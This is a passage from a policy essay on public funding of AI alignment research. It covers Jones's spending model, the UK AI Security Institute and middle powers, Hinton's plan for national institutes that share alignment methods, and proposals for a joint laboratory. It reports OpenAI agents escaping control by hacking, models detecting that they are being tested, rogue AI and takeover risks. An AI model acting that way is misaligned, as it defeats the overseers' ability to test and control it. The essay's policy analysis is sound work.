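Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, such as a risk between 0 and 2 per cent. Spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that 1 per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

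These shares look too high given the model's own inputs. Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years costs 158 per cent of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 draft seems to count ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. If both are counted over ten years, the first dollar spent buys roughly 40 cents' worth of safety, and the optimal spending in the baseline is zero.

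The conclusion would hold if the risk were higher. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, though these estimates were not limited to the next decade. At 5 per cent, the same first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety. So the model can support very large spending, but only if the risk is above the 1 per cent that makes the paper's argument so striking.

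The model also treats everyone as one population that chooses its spending together, so it leaves out the possibility that one country will wait for another to pay. Under the baseline assumptions, $100 million from the hypothetical country of 10 million would lower the risk by only about 0.01 in a million, nearly 180 times less than the country needs to break even. But that figure depends on the assumption that halving the removable risk takes a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion. Jones does not derive this assumption from evidence about research, and tries a wide range of alternatives. If the first few hundred million dollars pay for the best ideas, they could lower the risk far more per dollar than the model's curve implies.

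### What the country gets for itself

Ministers defend such programmes by pointing to returns that stay in the country, and rarely by citing the risk of extinction. If the $100 million programme also brought the country $60 million worth of expertise and business, it would break even at 0.8 in a million instead of 2 in a million.

Expertise is the most convincing of these returns. Anyone can read a published method, but a government also needs people who can tell whether it works on the system its hospitals are about to buy. In Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says UK AISI is "building scientific capability inside government". A country cannot easily free-ride on other countries' specialists, and doing research is one of the few ways to attract its own. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*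 notes that Britain runs its institute like a start-up and has schemes to recruit experts from universities and technology companies.

The claims about standards and industry are harder to check. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that testing models before release lets UK AISI contribute to emerging international standards. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, describes Britain as a global leader in AI safety and assurance (checking that systems are fit for use). But RUSI lists the institute alongside Google DeepMind, strong universities and Europe's highest concentration of start-ups and venture capital, and nobody can say how strong Britain's position would be without the institute.

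Countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have capable governments but do not lead in AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with about $10 million in funding, makes the more ambitious claim that these "middle powers" have real influence through chip and robotics supply chains, capital, markets, diplomacy and talent. It cites the European Union's AI Act, Britain's invention of the AI safety institute and Singapore's success in bringing American and Chinese researchers together on a shared agenda.

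*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who propose that middle powers admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept tests and independent audits. The countries would also pool money for safety research. The plan is meant to address the adoption problem, in which no single middle power has enough influence.

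However, most of the leverage in these proposals comes from markets and factories, and a country that makes essential chip equipment has that leverage whether or not it funds alignment research. Research makes the leverage more useful, because a government that wants to make foreign developers use a safer method must be able to specify the method and have people who can check that developers are using it.

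### Whether the money buys influence

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that middle powers are deceiving themselves. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that they cannot steer development in the United States or China and damage their own interests by trying. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and Leicht expects American developers to enlist Washington whenever a rule becomes burdensome. Leicht would have these countries protect themselves against misuse, job losses and dependence on foreign AI. (He is also an adviser to the Astralis programme, so the two camps are not far apart on whether middle powers matter.)

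Leicht's argument is strongest against laws and treaties meant to constrain foreign companies, but alignment research does not need to constrain anyone. If a Canadian team finds a method that makes models more reliable, an American company can adopt it because it is useful, and Canadians are safer even though their government has gained no influence. His objection therefore weakens the claim about leverage but does not affect the break-even calculation. It suggests that a government should not count influence as a return on its funding until it has actually gained some.

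Even supporters of a coalition admit that a middle power can do little alone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* covers a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, where one policy adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser took this as a reason to build the coalition. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a later joint statement by 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, that calls for controls on frontier models. Britain did not sign it, and so far it is only a call to action.

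Britain is the best available test of whether funding this research gives a country influence, and the result is mixed. Mint puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, against $10 million for its American counterpart. UK AISI has had early access to leading models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it lost access to some of them after the White House asked companies to withhold access, and it regained access in October after British lobbying.

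Leicht's side can say that one request from Washington was enough to end the access Britain had gained through years of spending. The institute's director wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, so the best-funded institute in the world had no more access to that model than countries that had spent nothing. The other side can point out that Britain got the decision reversed within weeks. It is hard to know how much the institute's expertise contributed, since Britain is also a close ally, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited a summit with King Charles. Narayan also cautioned that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

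There is also some evidence that UK AISI has influenced the models themselves. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, ways of getting round all of a model's safety rules, and pass what they find to the developers. Computer Weekly reports that finding one took them minutes in earlier models and several hours in later ones. Some of this improvement probably came from this testing, even though the government has no power to order companies to fix these weaknesses. But the companies also had their own reasons to fix them, and a model that is harder to jailbreak is not necessarily better aligned.

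## Hinton's proposal for national institutes that share alignment methods

A country that pays for alignment research gets more for its money if other countries also pay and share what they find. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that rival countries could share this research even while they compete to build the smartest AI. He proposes that each country have an institute that studies the country's own most capable AI systems to learn how to make AI not want to take over. The institutes would tell one another which methods worked but keep the systems secret.

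### What Hinton has said

Hinton has described the idea briefly, in talks and interviews. In an interview on 9 July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he called for an international effort to create research institutes that would work out how to train AI to be benevolent. He was most concerned with the most powerful systems. He said that bad actors will train malevolent AI, and that benevolent AI will have to control it because people won't be able to.

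Hinton took the idea to Shanghai later that month, in a speech at the World AI Conference. He compared humanity to someone with a tiger cub, who can either train it not to attack or get rid of it, and said that getting rid of AI is not an option. According to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025), he urged countries to form a community of safety institutes and share what makes AI benevolent, even if they refuse to share what makes it smarter. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, report his reasoning that a country that found a good way to prevent a takeover would gladly tell the others, because it would not want their AI taking over either.

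Hinton gives the fullest version of his proposal in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Each institute would get access to its country's smartest AI, test whether a technique stops it from wanting to take over, and share the technique without revealing how the AI works. Hinton thinks this is possible because stopping AI from wanting to take over is "more or less independent" of making it smarter. He suggested that some European countries, Singapore and South Korea could start, perhaps with China as a very important partner. He did not expect the United States to join while Donald Trump is president. As a precedent, he cited the space station, where Americans and Russians worked together while their governments were getting along very badly.

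Hinton's own idea for making AI benevolent is to give it something like a mother's instincts, as Fortune (2025) reported from a Las Vegas conference that August. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Yann LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what LeCun had been proposing for years, AI that can only pursue objectives people give it, within hard-wired guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. The two ideas differ on who is in charge, because a mother does what is good for her baby rather than what it orders. Neither comes with a proven training method, and Hinton called his "the best I can do here, so far" at a later talk in Toronto, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. He told Zhao that a maternal AI could rewrite its own code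 but would not want to stop caring. By October 2026 he was less confident and questioned whether the maternal drive would last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

In 2026 Hinton also called for quicker remedies. Charter97's *Что, по мнению «крестного отца ИИ», должно сделать человечество?* (2026), a Russian-language summary of an interview in The Atlantic, reports that he wants an independent state body to test AI systems before release, as regulators do with medicines. He also wants the United States and China to agree on safety rules, and thought they had perhaps a year to do so. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that in October Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed a letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for models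 that can hack. None of these remedies covers how to train a benevolent system, so the institutes would still have that to work on.

### The four premises

Hinton does not number his premises, but his argument needs four:

1. No government wants AI to replace humans or take control from them.
2. Methods for making AI benevolent are separable from methods for making it more intelligent.
3. Institutes can share their results, and check one another's, without exposing the systems they studied.
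4. A method found on one model will also work on other models, including more capable ones.

The first two premises can partly make up for each other. Suppose that a government is deciding whether to give a rival an alignment method. Sharing lowers the chance that the rival's AI escapes control by p, and an escape would cost the government L. Sharing may also raise the chance that the rival pulls decisively ahead by q, which would cost it M. The government gains by sharing if

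p × L > q × M

If p is 1 percentage point and q is 3, the government should share only if it thinks an AI takeover would be more than three times as bad as losing the race. If the method doesn't improve the rival's capabilities or military, q is close to zero, and even a government that thinks takeover very unlikely has little reason to withhold it. Sceptical governments might therefore still join, but only if separability holds almost completely.

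### Whether governments want the same thing

Hinton expects rivals to cooperate on some AI risks but not others. He thinks the United States and China both want to prevent an AI takeover and to stop AI from making new viruses easy to create. He expects no cooperation on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, because each country wants an advantage over the other in those areas.

The break-in at Hugging Face makes that distinction harder to maintain. OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control by hacking, so an institute trying to prevent another such escape would have to study models that are good at hacking, and its research would interest any military.

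A government also has to believe that takeover is a real possibility. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, a figure that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This would persuade someone who accepts the 10 per cent, but Huang disputes that figure, and Hinton himself had told an interviewer in July 2025 that such numbers are gut feelings. The better answer to a sceptical government is that it gives up very little by sharing a separable method.

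States may also disagree about whom AI should obey. Hinton raised a version of this objection himself when he told Zhao that human values conflict, so asking AI to align with them is like asking for a line parallel to two lines at right angles. His proposal avoids some of this difficulty because it requires less agreement. The Chinese and American governments could agree that an AI system should not deceive its operators, copy itself without permission or resist being switched off, and still disagree about what the operators should use it for.

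But an AI system that never deceives or resists its operators is also more useful to a bad government. Hinton says that AI makes it very easy for governments to suppress dissent, in both the United States and China. Armies would also prefer drones that reliably follow orders. So sharing a method can make a rival stronger without making its AI more intelligent, because the rival can trust its AI with more. A maternal AI might meet this objection by refusing to harm people no matter who gave the order, but then a government that wants obedient weapons would have no use for the method.

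### Separability, case by case

Hinton put the case for separability most briefly in November 2026, when he introduced Christiano's lectures in Toronto. "Being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). The coin game supports him, since the program ran and jumped well but had the wrong goal. But this is a point about finished systems, while separability is about methods, and one training method can change both a system's skills and its goals.

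*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways in which cooperation on safety research could backfire. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. The severity of these risks depends a good deal on the kind of alignment work.

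Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's ratings of a model's answers, is the best-known case of a safety method that also made AI more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. A rival that obtained the method before OpenAI used it would have gained a much better product. A similar procedure, in which a program checks answers instead of human raters, has since made models better at mathematics and coding. Sharing the basic method today would not help a rival, because every serious developer already has it.

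Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. An institute might use their methods to find out whether a model that gives honest answers in tests is also tracking whether it is being watched. A rival's engineers could use the same tools to find and fix the cause of their model's poor performance on long calculations. Findings about how models work have also helped people design new ones. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used small test tasks to guide their development of an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. One of those tasks came from interpretability research on how transformers continue a repeated pattern.

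Interpretability research aims to find out how a model works, so it also fits badly with Hinton's condition that institutes should not reveal how their smartest AI works. An institute could share its software and demonstrate it on a model that anyone can download, but it would probably have to keep secret what it learned by using the software on the country's best system.

Hinton's example of an alignment technique is filtering the training data. He would not teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, and he thinks developers should be similarly careful, though he does not expect filtering to solve the whole problem. Filtering looks much easier to separate from work on capabilities, because its direct effect is to leave a model knowing less. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from UK AISI, removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of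 some fairly small models. These models knew much less about that subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated tests.

A rival that received the filter would gain little capability from it, except that a program that recognises dangerous biology well enough to remove it can also be used to collect it. Institutes could keep such filters secret and share those for less sensitive material. General advice on selecting good training data, however, makes models more capable, and companies guard it closely. Filtering's effect on what a system knows is also much clearer than its effect on what the system will try to do.

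The most important case for superintelligence is supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Human feedback works only if people can recognise a good answer. To study what happens when they can't, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model in place of the human. In 2023 they trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was often wrong. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, and with one change to the training it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

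Progress on supervising work that nobody can check would help a rival a great deal. Developers find it easiest to improve a model at tasks whose results they can check, such as passing a programming test. A reliable method for supervising other work would let them train models to get better at science, military planning or AI research. They could also use it to detect whether a superintelligent system was deceiving them, so a government that shared the method for that purpose would also be giving rivals a way to build more capable models.

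Specifying values, which means deciding what a system should aim for and writing it down, is at the other extreme, because a rival would gain almost no capability from reading the result. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long documents on how their models should behave. But this is the hardest work to share politically. Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and few other governments would adopt that text. Institutes could still share what they learn about writing these documents, such as whether a model follows general principles more reliably than detailed rules.

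Hinton's phrase "more or less independent" is about right for data filtering and value specification, but much too optimistic for supervision. He could reply that governments should share supervision methods anyway, because without them everyone's most capable systems would be dangerous. That may be true, but this argument gives up the claim that alignment methods are separable from capabilities, and relies entirely on governments fearing AI takeover more than they fear one another.

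The country with the best models also has more to lose by sharing. It may give away part of its lead, while a country with weaker models gives away little that the leaders could use to get further ahead. This is another reason to expect the United States to join late, whoever is president.

### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical safety in which people have proposed or begun cooperation. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not rule out cooperation on any of the four.

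| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors see secret hardware, or one side builds in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common standard for reporting AI incidents | States promote standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems |
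| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking skills | The tests reveal national secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

Evaluation methods can be sensitive because testers want to know the most that a model can do, and the techniques they use to find out can also improve the product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks and is now part of the standing instructions for some models. Most national institutes began with evaluation, so their main expertise is in one of the areas that rivals will find harder to share. Rivals could avoid some of the difficulty by choosing less sensitive subjects to evaluate, such as whether a model gives biased or false answers.

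The four areas do not include research into training methods, which is the centre of Hinton's proposal. The closest is work on systems that monitor an AI while it runs. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could jointly test how well such monitors work without many of the risks of testing the AI itself. This is useful, but a monitor catches bad behaviour without removing the disposition behind it.

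They also describe a precedent closer to Hinton's idea than the space station. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons. Hinton hopes countries can share alignment methods in the same way. But permissive action links are added to a finished bomb, while most alignment methods are part of how developers make the AI, so explaining a method may also mean explaining some of how the AI is made.

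Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, ahead of Britain, though most American papers have no foreign co-author. Anyone can already read a published method, but Hinton's institutes would add tests on the most capable systems, which academics usually cannot run, and perhaps methods that companies have kept private.

### Checking results without seeing the model

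Governments often cannot check what a rival tells them, but they can test a method the rival shares. If a Korean institute shares a training method that makes models less deceptive, a Chinese institute can try it on a Chinese model and see whether it works, without having to trust the Koreans or see their system. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, noted at the Shanghai conference that China's leading models tend to have open weights, which anyone can download and retrain, so institutes elsewhere could run their tests on the same model.

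This works less well for the most important claims. If an American institute reported that a method still worked on a system far ahead of everyone else's, no other country would have a comparable system to test it on, and letting foreigners inspect the American one would give away what the institute was trying to protect. Even an honest institute may be mistaken about its own model. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) notes that the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, warns that testing is becoming harder because models increasingly recognise that they are being studied. A method that seemed to make a model benevolent might only have taught it to behave well in tests, and a second institute that used the same tests would get the same false result.

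Technical checks could help with some of this. Bucknall and colleagues discuss audits that outsiders can verify, including ways to confirm that a developer trained a given model on a given dataset. A country might be able to use such a check to show that it had really applied a filter it recommends. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see. The tools for AI are mostly immature. Bucknall and colleagues describe formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, as severely underdeveloped for language models. Confirming a model's training data would also not establish what goals it had learned.

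An institute might also lie, but it has little reason to recommend a method that it knows does not work, because if the method fails in a rival's superintelligent system, the institute's own country suffers too. Shared code could be used for sabotage, which is a good reason to develop it in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws. A government is more likely to withhold information than to lie or commit sabotage. It might keep a method secret because the method also improves products, or hide a failure because reporting it would reveal what its best model can do. The other countries might never find out, but they would still have whatever the institute did share, and Hinton thinks any collaboration is much better than none.

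### From one model to the next

A method that an institute shares is useful to others only if it works on models besides the institute's own. Human feedback is an encouraging precedent. Developers in many countries have used it on many different models, partly because most language models have a similar design. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested also found methods that still worked on somewhat larger models.

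Neither result provides much evidence about superintelligence. Human feedback is likely to fail once systems become more capable than the people who rate them, and Chen and colleagues studied only small models and failures that already had benchmarks. A more capable system may fail in ways that a smaller one can't, such as by working out that it is being tested, and evidence from small models would not rule that out.

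Hinton's design addresses this by having each institute test methods on its own country's smartest AI. But the countries he expects to start the effort, in Europe and Asia, do not have the smartest AI. Singapore could show that a method works on the models it has or can download, but it could not check whether the method also works on whatever American companies build next. If China joined, the institutes could test on much stronger systems, but they would still lack the most capable American models unless companies let foreign institutes use them. Britain's loss of access in September 2026 shows how uncertain that is.

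The problem gets worse while an institute tests a method and writes up the results. If that takes six months, the newest systems will by then handle tasks about four times as long as the tested systems could, assuming METR's faster doubling rate. Institutes would have to repeat their tests on each new generation of models and share failures as promptly as successes.

### If the race continues

Hinton's proposal does not require anyone to slow down, which makes it easier to accept than a treaty to halt development but also invites the objection that countries will race regardless. A company that expects to lose its lead within weeks may ignore a shared method that would take months to apply. Bengio argues that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement because each wants the other to follow some rules, as happened with nuclear weapons. Such rules could make companies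 use the methods, which the institutes could not do unless their governments gave them powers that Hinton has not asked for.

Whether developers adopt a shared method therefore depends largely on how much extra training it requires and how it affects the model's usefulness. If it takes an extra day of training and leaves the model as useful as before, a company will probably adopt it even while racing its competitors. If it makes the model a third less useful, the company probably won't, unless its competitors have to do the same. Companies adopted human feedback quickly because it made their models more useful, but a government would be reluctant to give a rival such a method for the same reason. The methods that best suit Hinton's institutes add little to a model's capabilities, require little extra training, and don't make the model much less useful. Data filtering may be one of them,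 but nobody has yet found one that would make a superintelligent system safe.

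## One international laboratory or many national institutes

Hinton would leave alignment research with separate national institutes that share their methods but not their models. Others would pool the work in one joint laboratory, spread it across several laboratories that share nearly everything, or have the United States do most of it alone. The choice affects how much computing power each team gets and how much everyone loses if a single team or government goes wrong.

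### Four designs

In his Journal of Democracy essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of independent laboratories. In the same year, Ho and colleagues described an "AI Safety Project", a joint research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, called for an American crash programme.

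| | National institutes | Bengio's network | AI Safety Project | American crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each government, for its own | Mostly the governments of member democracies, which may pool part of the money | Members jointly, and they need not all be governments | The US government |
| Who governs | Each government | The laboratories themselves, under a multilateral umbrella body | Left open, though the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably lead at first | Officials at the Department of Energy or another civilian agency |
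| Does it build frontier models? | No, it studies its country's models | Yes | No, it gets access from companies | Yes, larger ones than companies can afford |
| Who sees the results | Other institutes see the methods but not the models | Member laboratories, though some safety methods go to every country | Everyone sees the safety findings, and members share inventions with commercial value | Cleared staff see the riskiest work, and outside scientists can study other large models |

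Bengio expects regulation to fail somewhere and wants a "Plan B" for when a powerful AI system pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person gave it those goals. The laboratories he proposes would build AI systems to defend against such "rogue AIs". The defenders would have to be more intelligent than the attackers, so the laboratories would work on capabilities as well as alignment. They would keep much of the research secret, because a terrorist or a rogue AI could read anything they published and plan around it. Bengio wants the laboratories to be non-profit because investors would push for growth, and independent of government because governments would be tempted to use the technology against other countries or their own opponents. The rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance.

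Hammond wants the government to discover what dangerous models can do years before companies can afford to build them. Under his plan, companies could continue low-risk work as before. They would have to disclose plans for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, and accept tests and audits. The largest training runs could take place only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. Researchers there could train a model to behave badly and study the result, which Hammond considers too risky for a private company. The government would also compel companies to work together on alignment.

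In 2023, the money looked easy to find. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, and that of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, so a few billion dollars would have bought a model far beyond anything on the market. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending enough on compute and infrastructure to use up that $24 billion in about seven months. The American government could still outspend any one company, but the amount required would no longer be what Hammond called "pocket change".

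Both plans could easily speed up AI development. Hammond's programme would train models that the market would not yet have produced. Bengio's laboratories would share capability advances, and he counts the faster collective progress as a benefit. The AI Safety Project carries less of this risk because it would not train frontier models, although its alignment methods could improve products.

The Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is a more centralised plan than any of these. *We can prevent AI disaster* describes it as the only organisation in the world that would be legally allowed to do high-risk AI research. That would remove the competition between companies, but it would require the kind of worldwide agreement that governments have so far been unwilling to make.

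### What made CERN work

Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, when many of Europe's best scientists were leaving for the United States. Particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities, and then for small countries. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute much of CERN's success to its founding treaty. The treaty commits members to stable funding over decades, so projects can outlast the governments that approved them. Researchers come to one site for months or years, then take what they learned back to their own universities and companies.

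CERN had 23 member states by mid-2024. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but has only one vote. Chatham House notes that this keeps any single member from abusing its position, and that CERN's legal immunities give it more protection from political pressure than even national laboratories have. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of institutions helped design and build its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, over a decade. Physicists publish what they find there, and in 1993 CERN put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain.

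CERN is a single laboratory, but two separate teams there, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors on the same accelerator, and each found the Higgs boson in 2012. Having two detectors cost more, but it let physicists check each team's result against the other's. An alignment laboratory could likewise share its computers among teams that disagree about how to use them.

CERN's independence would be harder to reproduce, because CERN owns its accelerators, while companies own the most capable AI models. Ho and colleagues propose getting access through agreements with the developers, but acknowledge that these may be hard to negotiate. To reduce the risk that a visiting researcher copies a model, trains an imitation on its answers or works out how to build another, they suggest limiting membership and giving each researcher only the access their work requires.

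Chatham House thinks an international body might be unusually well placed to broker this access. But legal immunities would protect only the laboratory, not the companies that supply it, so it could lose access to their models as suddenly as Britain did in September 2026.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that CERN can include adversaries because particle physics has few military uses, whereas frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset and an obvious target for spies. Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable.

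A public AI laboratory would also have to compete with companies for researchers. Particle physicists who want to use the largest accelerator have to go to CERN, but alignment researchers who want to study the best models can join the companies that made them. Chatham House warns that a public body without such models may struggle to attract people. Ho and colleagues suggest letting company researchers hold a second post at the joint laboratory.

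### When a large laboratory is worth having

The best reason to centralise is that some experiments are too large for any one institute. The European Union's "AI factories", for example, give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint published by the Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, reports that the EU caps its computing investment in each factory at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's leading chips. OpenAI and others were then building clusters of more than 100,000. Ten factories would have half as many chips as one such cluster, spread over ten sites.

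Skilled people are spread out too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the best safety engineer and the best security engineer each help only one project, which may not be the leading one. He proposes gradually merging the efforts of many companies and countries into a single civilian project. It would secure its chips and data centres first, then work on safety, and only then push capabilities well beyond human level. If the project were far enough ahead, it could slow down whenever the safety work needed more time. Brundage concedes that nobody has a detailed plan that would make joining attractive to companies and governments.

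Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, likes the general idea. He said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as human-level AI approached, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He was answering a question about whether he would support a pause if every other major company agreed to one. That agreement would be hard to get, and a joint laboratory would not by itself persuade the other companies.

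The value of centralisation depends on the research. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested used so little computing power that almost any institute could afford to run them. Ho and colleagues think that researchers can develop evaluations by sending a model questions over the internet. They also think that interpretability work requires a model's internal parameters, but not necessarily those of the newest model. National institutes could do all of this separately.

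The case for a large laboratory is much stronger for failures that appear only in the most capable models, and for training methods that researchers have to test at full scale. These may be the most important problems for superintelligence. But to work on them without depending on companies, a laboratory would have to build a frontier model itself, which could speed up the AI race.

### Ten teams, ten chances of a leak

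Suppose that governments fund ten teams, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding a useful alignment method. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If all ten pursue the same idea, and it either works for everyone or for no one, the chance of success is only 0.1. Bengio argues similarly for several laboratories, and observes that the early advances in deep learning came from just a few groups that built on one another's work.

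One large laboratory could also house ten teams. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that even a project run by the US government give each alignment approach its own team, because nobody knows which will work. The teams would still share a director, who could close the unfashionable ones. National institutes are less exposed to that risk, but they may all copy the most prestigious institute, which would make their research less diverse. They will also pay several times for the same computers and tests. Some of that duplication is useful, because an institute that repeats another's experiment may find a mistake.

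For secrets, the same arithmetic favours having fewer laboratories. If ten laboratories share everything and each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious theft in a given year, the chance that thieves get the secrets from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A single laboratory with the same defences would have a 5 per cent chance of a leak, or somewhat more because it would be a more tempting target, but it could also spend more on guards and secure hardware. Bengio's network is especially vulnerable because its members would share capability research that they want to keep from the rest of the world. Institutes that share only alignment methods, and keep their models at home, have much less to lose from a leak at one of them.

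Brundage would limit the damage from leaks by letting each employee learn only some of the project's technical secrets. He worries that this could go too far and make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests tiers of security, with open research at one level and sensitive work at another. Tiers suit alignment research fairly well, since a method for filtering training data needs far less protection than a frontier model.

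Bengio also proposes having several laboratories as a protection against a catastrophic accident. If one created a rogue AI, the others could use systems at least as capable to resist it. This assumes that defenders with equal capabilities can win, which may not be true against an engineered virus or a very fast cyberattack. Each additional frontier laboratory is also another place where a rogue AI could originate. Having several laboratories is more convincing as a protection against political misuse, because a government that seized one would not have a monopoly.

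### When a government changes its mind

It is easier to change a crash programme's purpose than to cut its budget. Hammond proposed a Manhattan Project for safety in 2023. The following year, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. A government could use the same data centres and many of the same staff for either project. The US government has already reversed itself once on AI safety, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts. President Biden's 2023 order required companies that trained very large models to report their safety tests, but it had been revoked by the end of January 2025.

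Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but suggests how to make such a project safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. The project would set limits in advance at which work must stop, and both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause. These safeguards would help against a reckless manager, but less against a president and Congress who both wanted to go faster, because Congress could revoke the board's powers.

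With separate national institutes, one government's change of mind affects only its own institute, and no country has to rely on foreign decisions for its security. If a treaty set up a joint laboratory, no member could end it alone, but governments take years to negotiate a treaty, while Britain could announce its institute without waiting for any other country to agree. A joint laboratory could still build its computing centre faster than CERN built its collider, because it can add chips in stages.

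Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western AI companies, and considers the F-35 fighter programme a closer model than CERN. Allies in that programme get access to technology and contracts according to what they contribute. Belfield ranks an allied AI project above both private and purely national ones for legitimacy, safety and three other qualities, but second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns, and an American-led AI project would leave the allies dependent on the United States.

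The more members share, the more they have to trust one another. Bengio would admit only democracies to his network, because he thinks authoritarian governments make worse decisions and care more about keeping power. That would make it easier to exchange secrets but would exclude China. To partly make up for this, he would have the umbrella body work with a global organisation, possibly linked to the United Nations, that sets safety standards for all countries. Hinton's institutes could include China from the start because they would exchange much less.

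### Europe's attempt

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. The Centre for Future Generations designed one that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would run its own research teams and give grants to outside groups, and member countries would keep ultimate control. The EU's close partners, such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, could join at the start.

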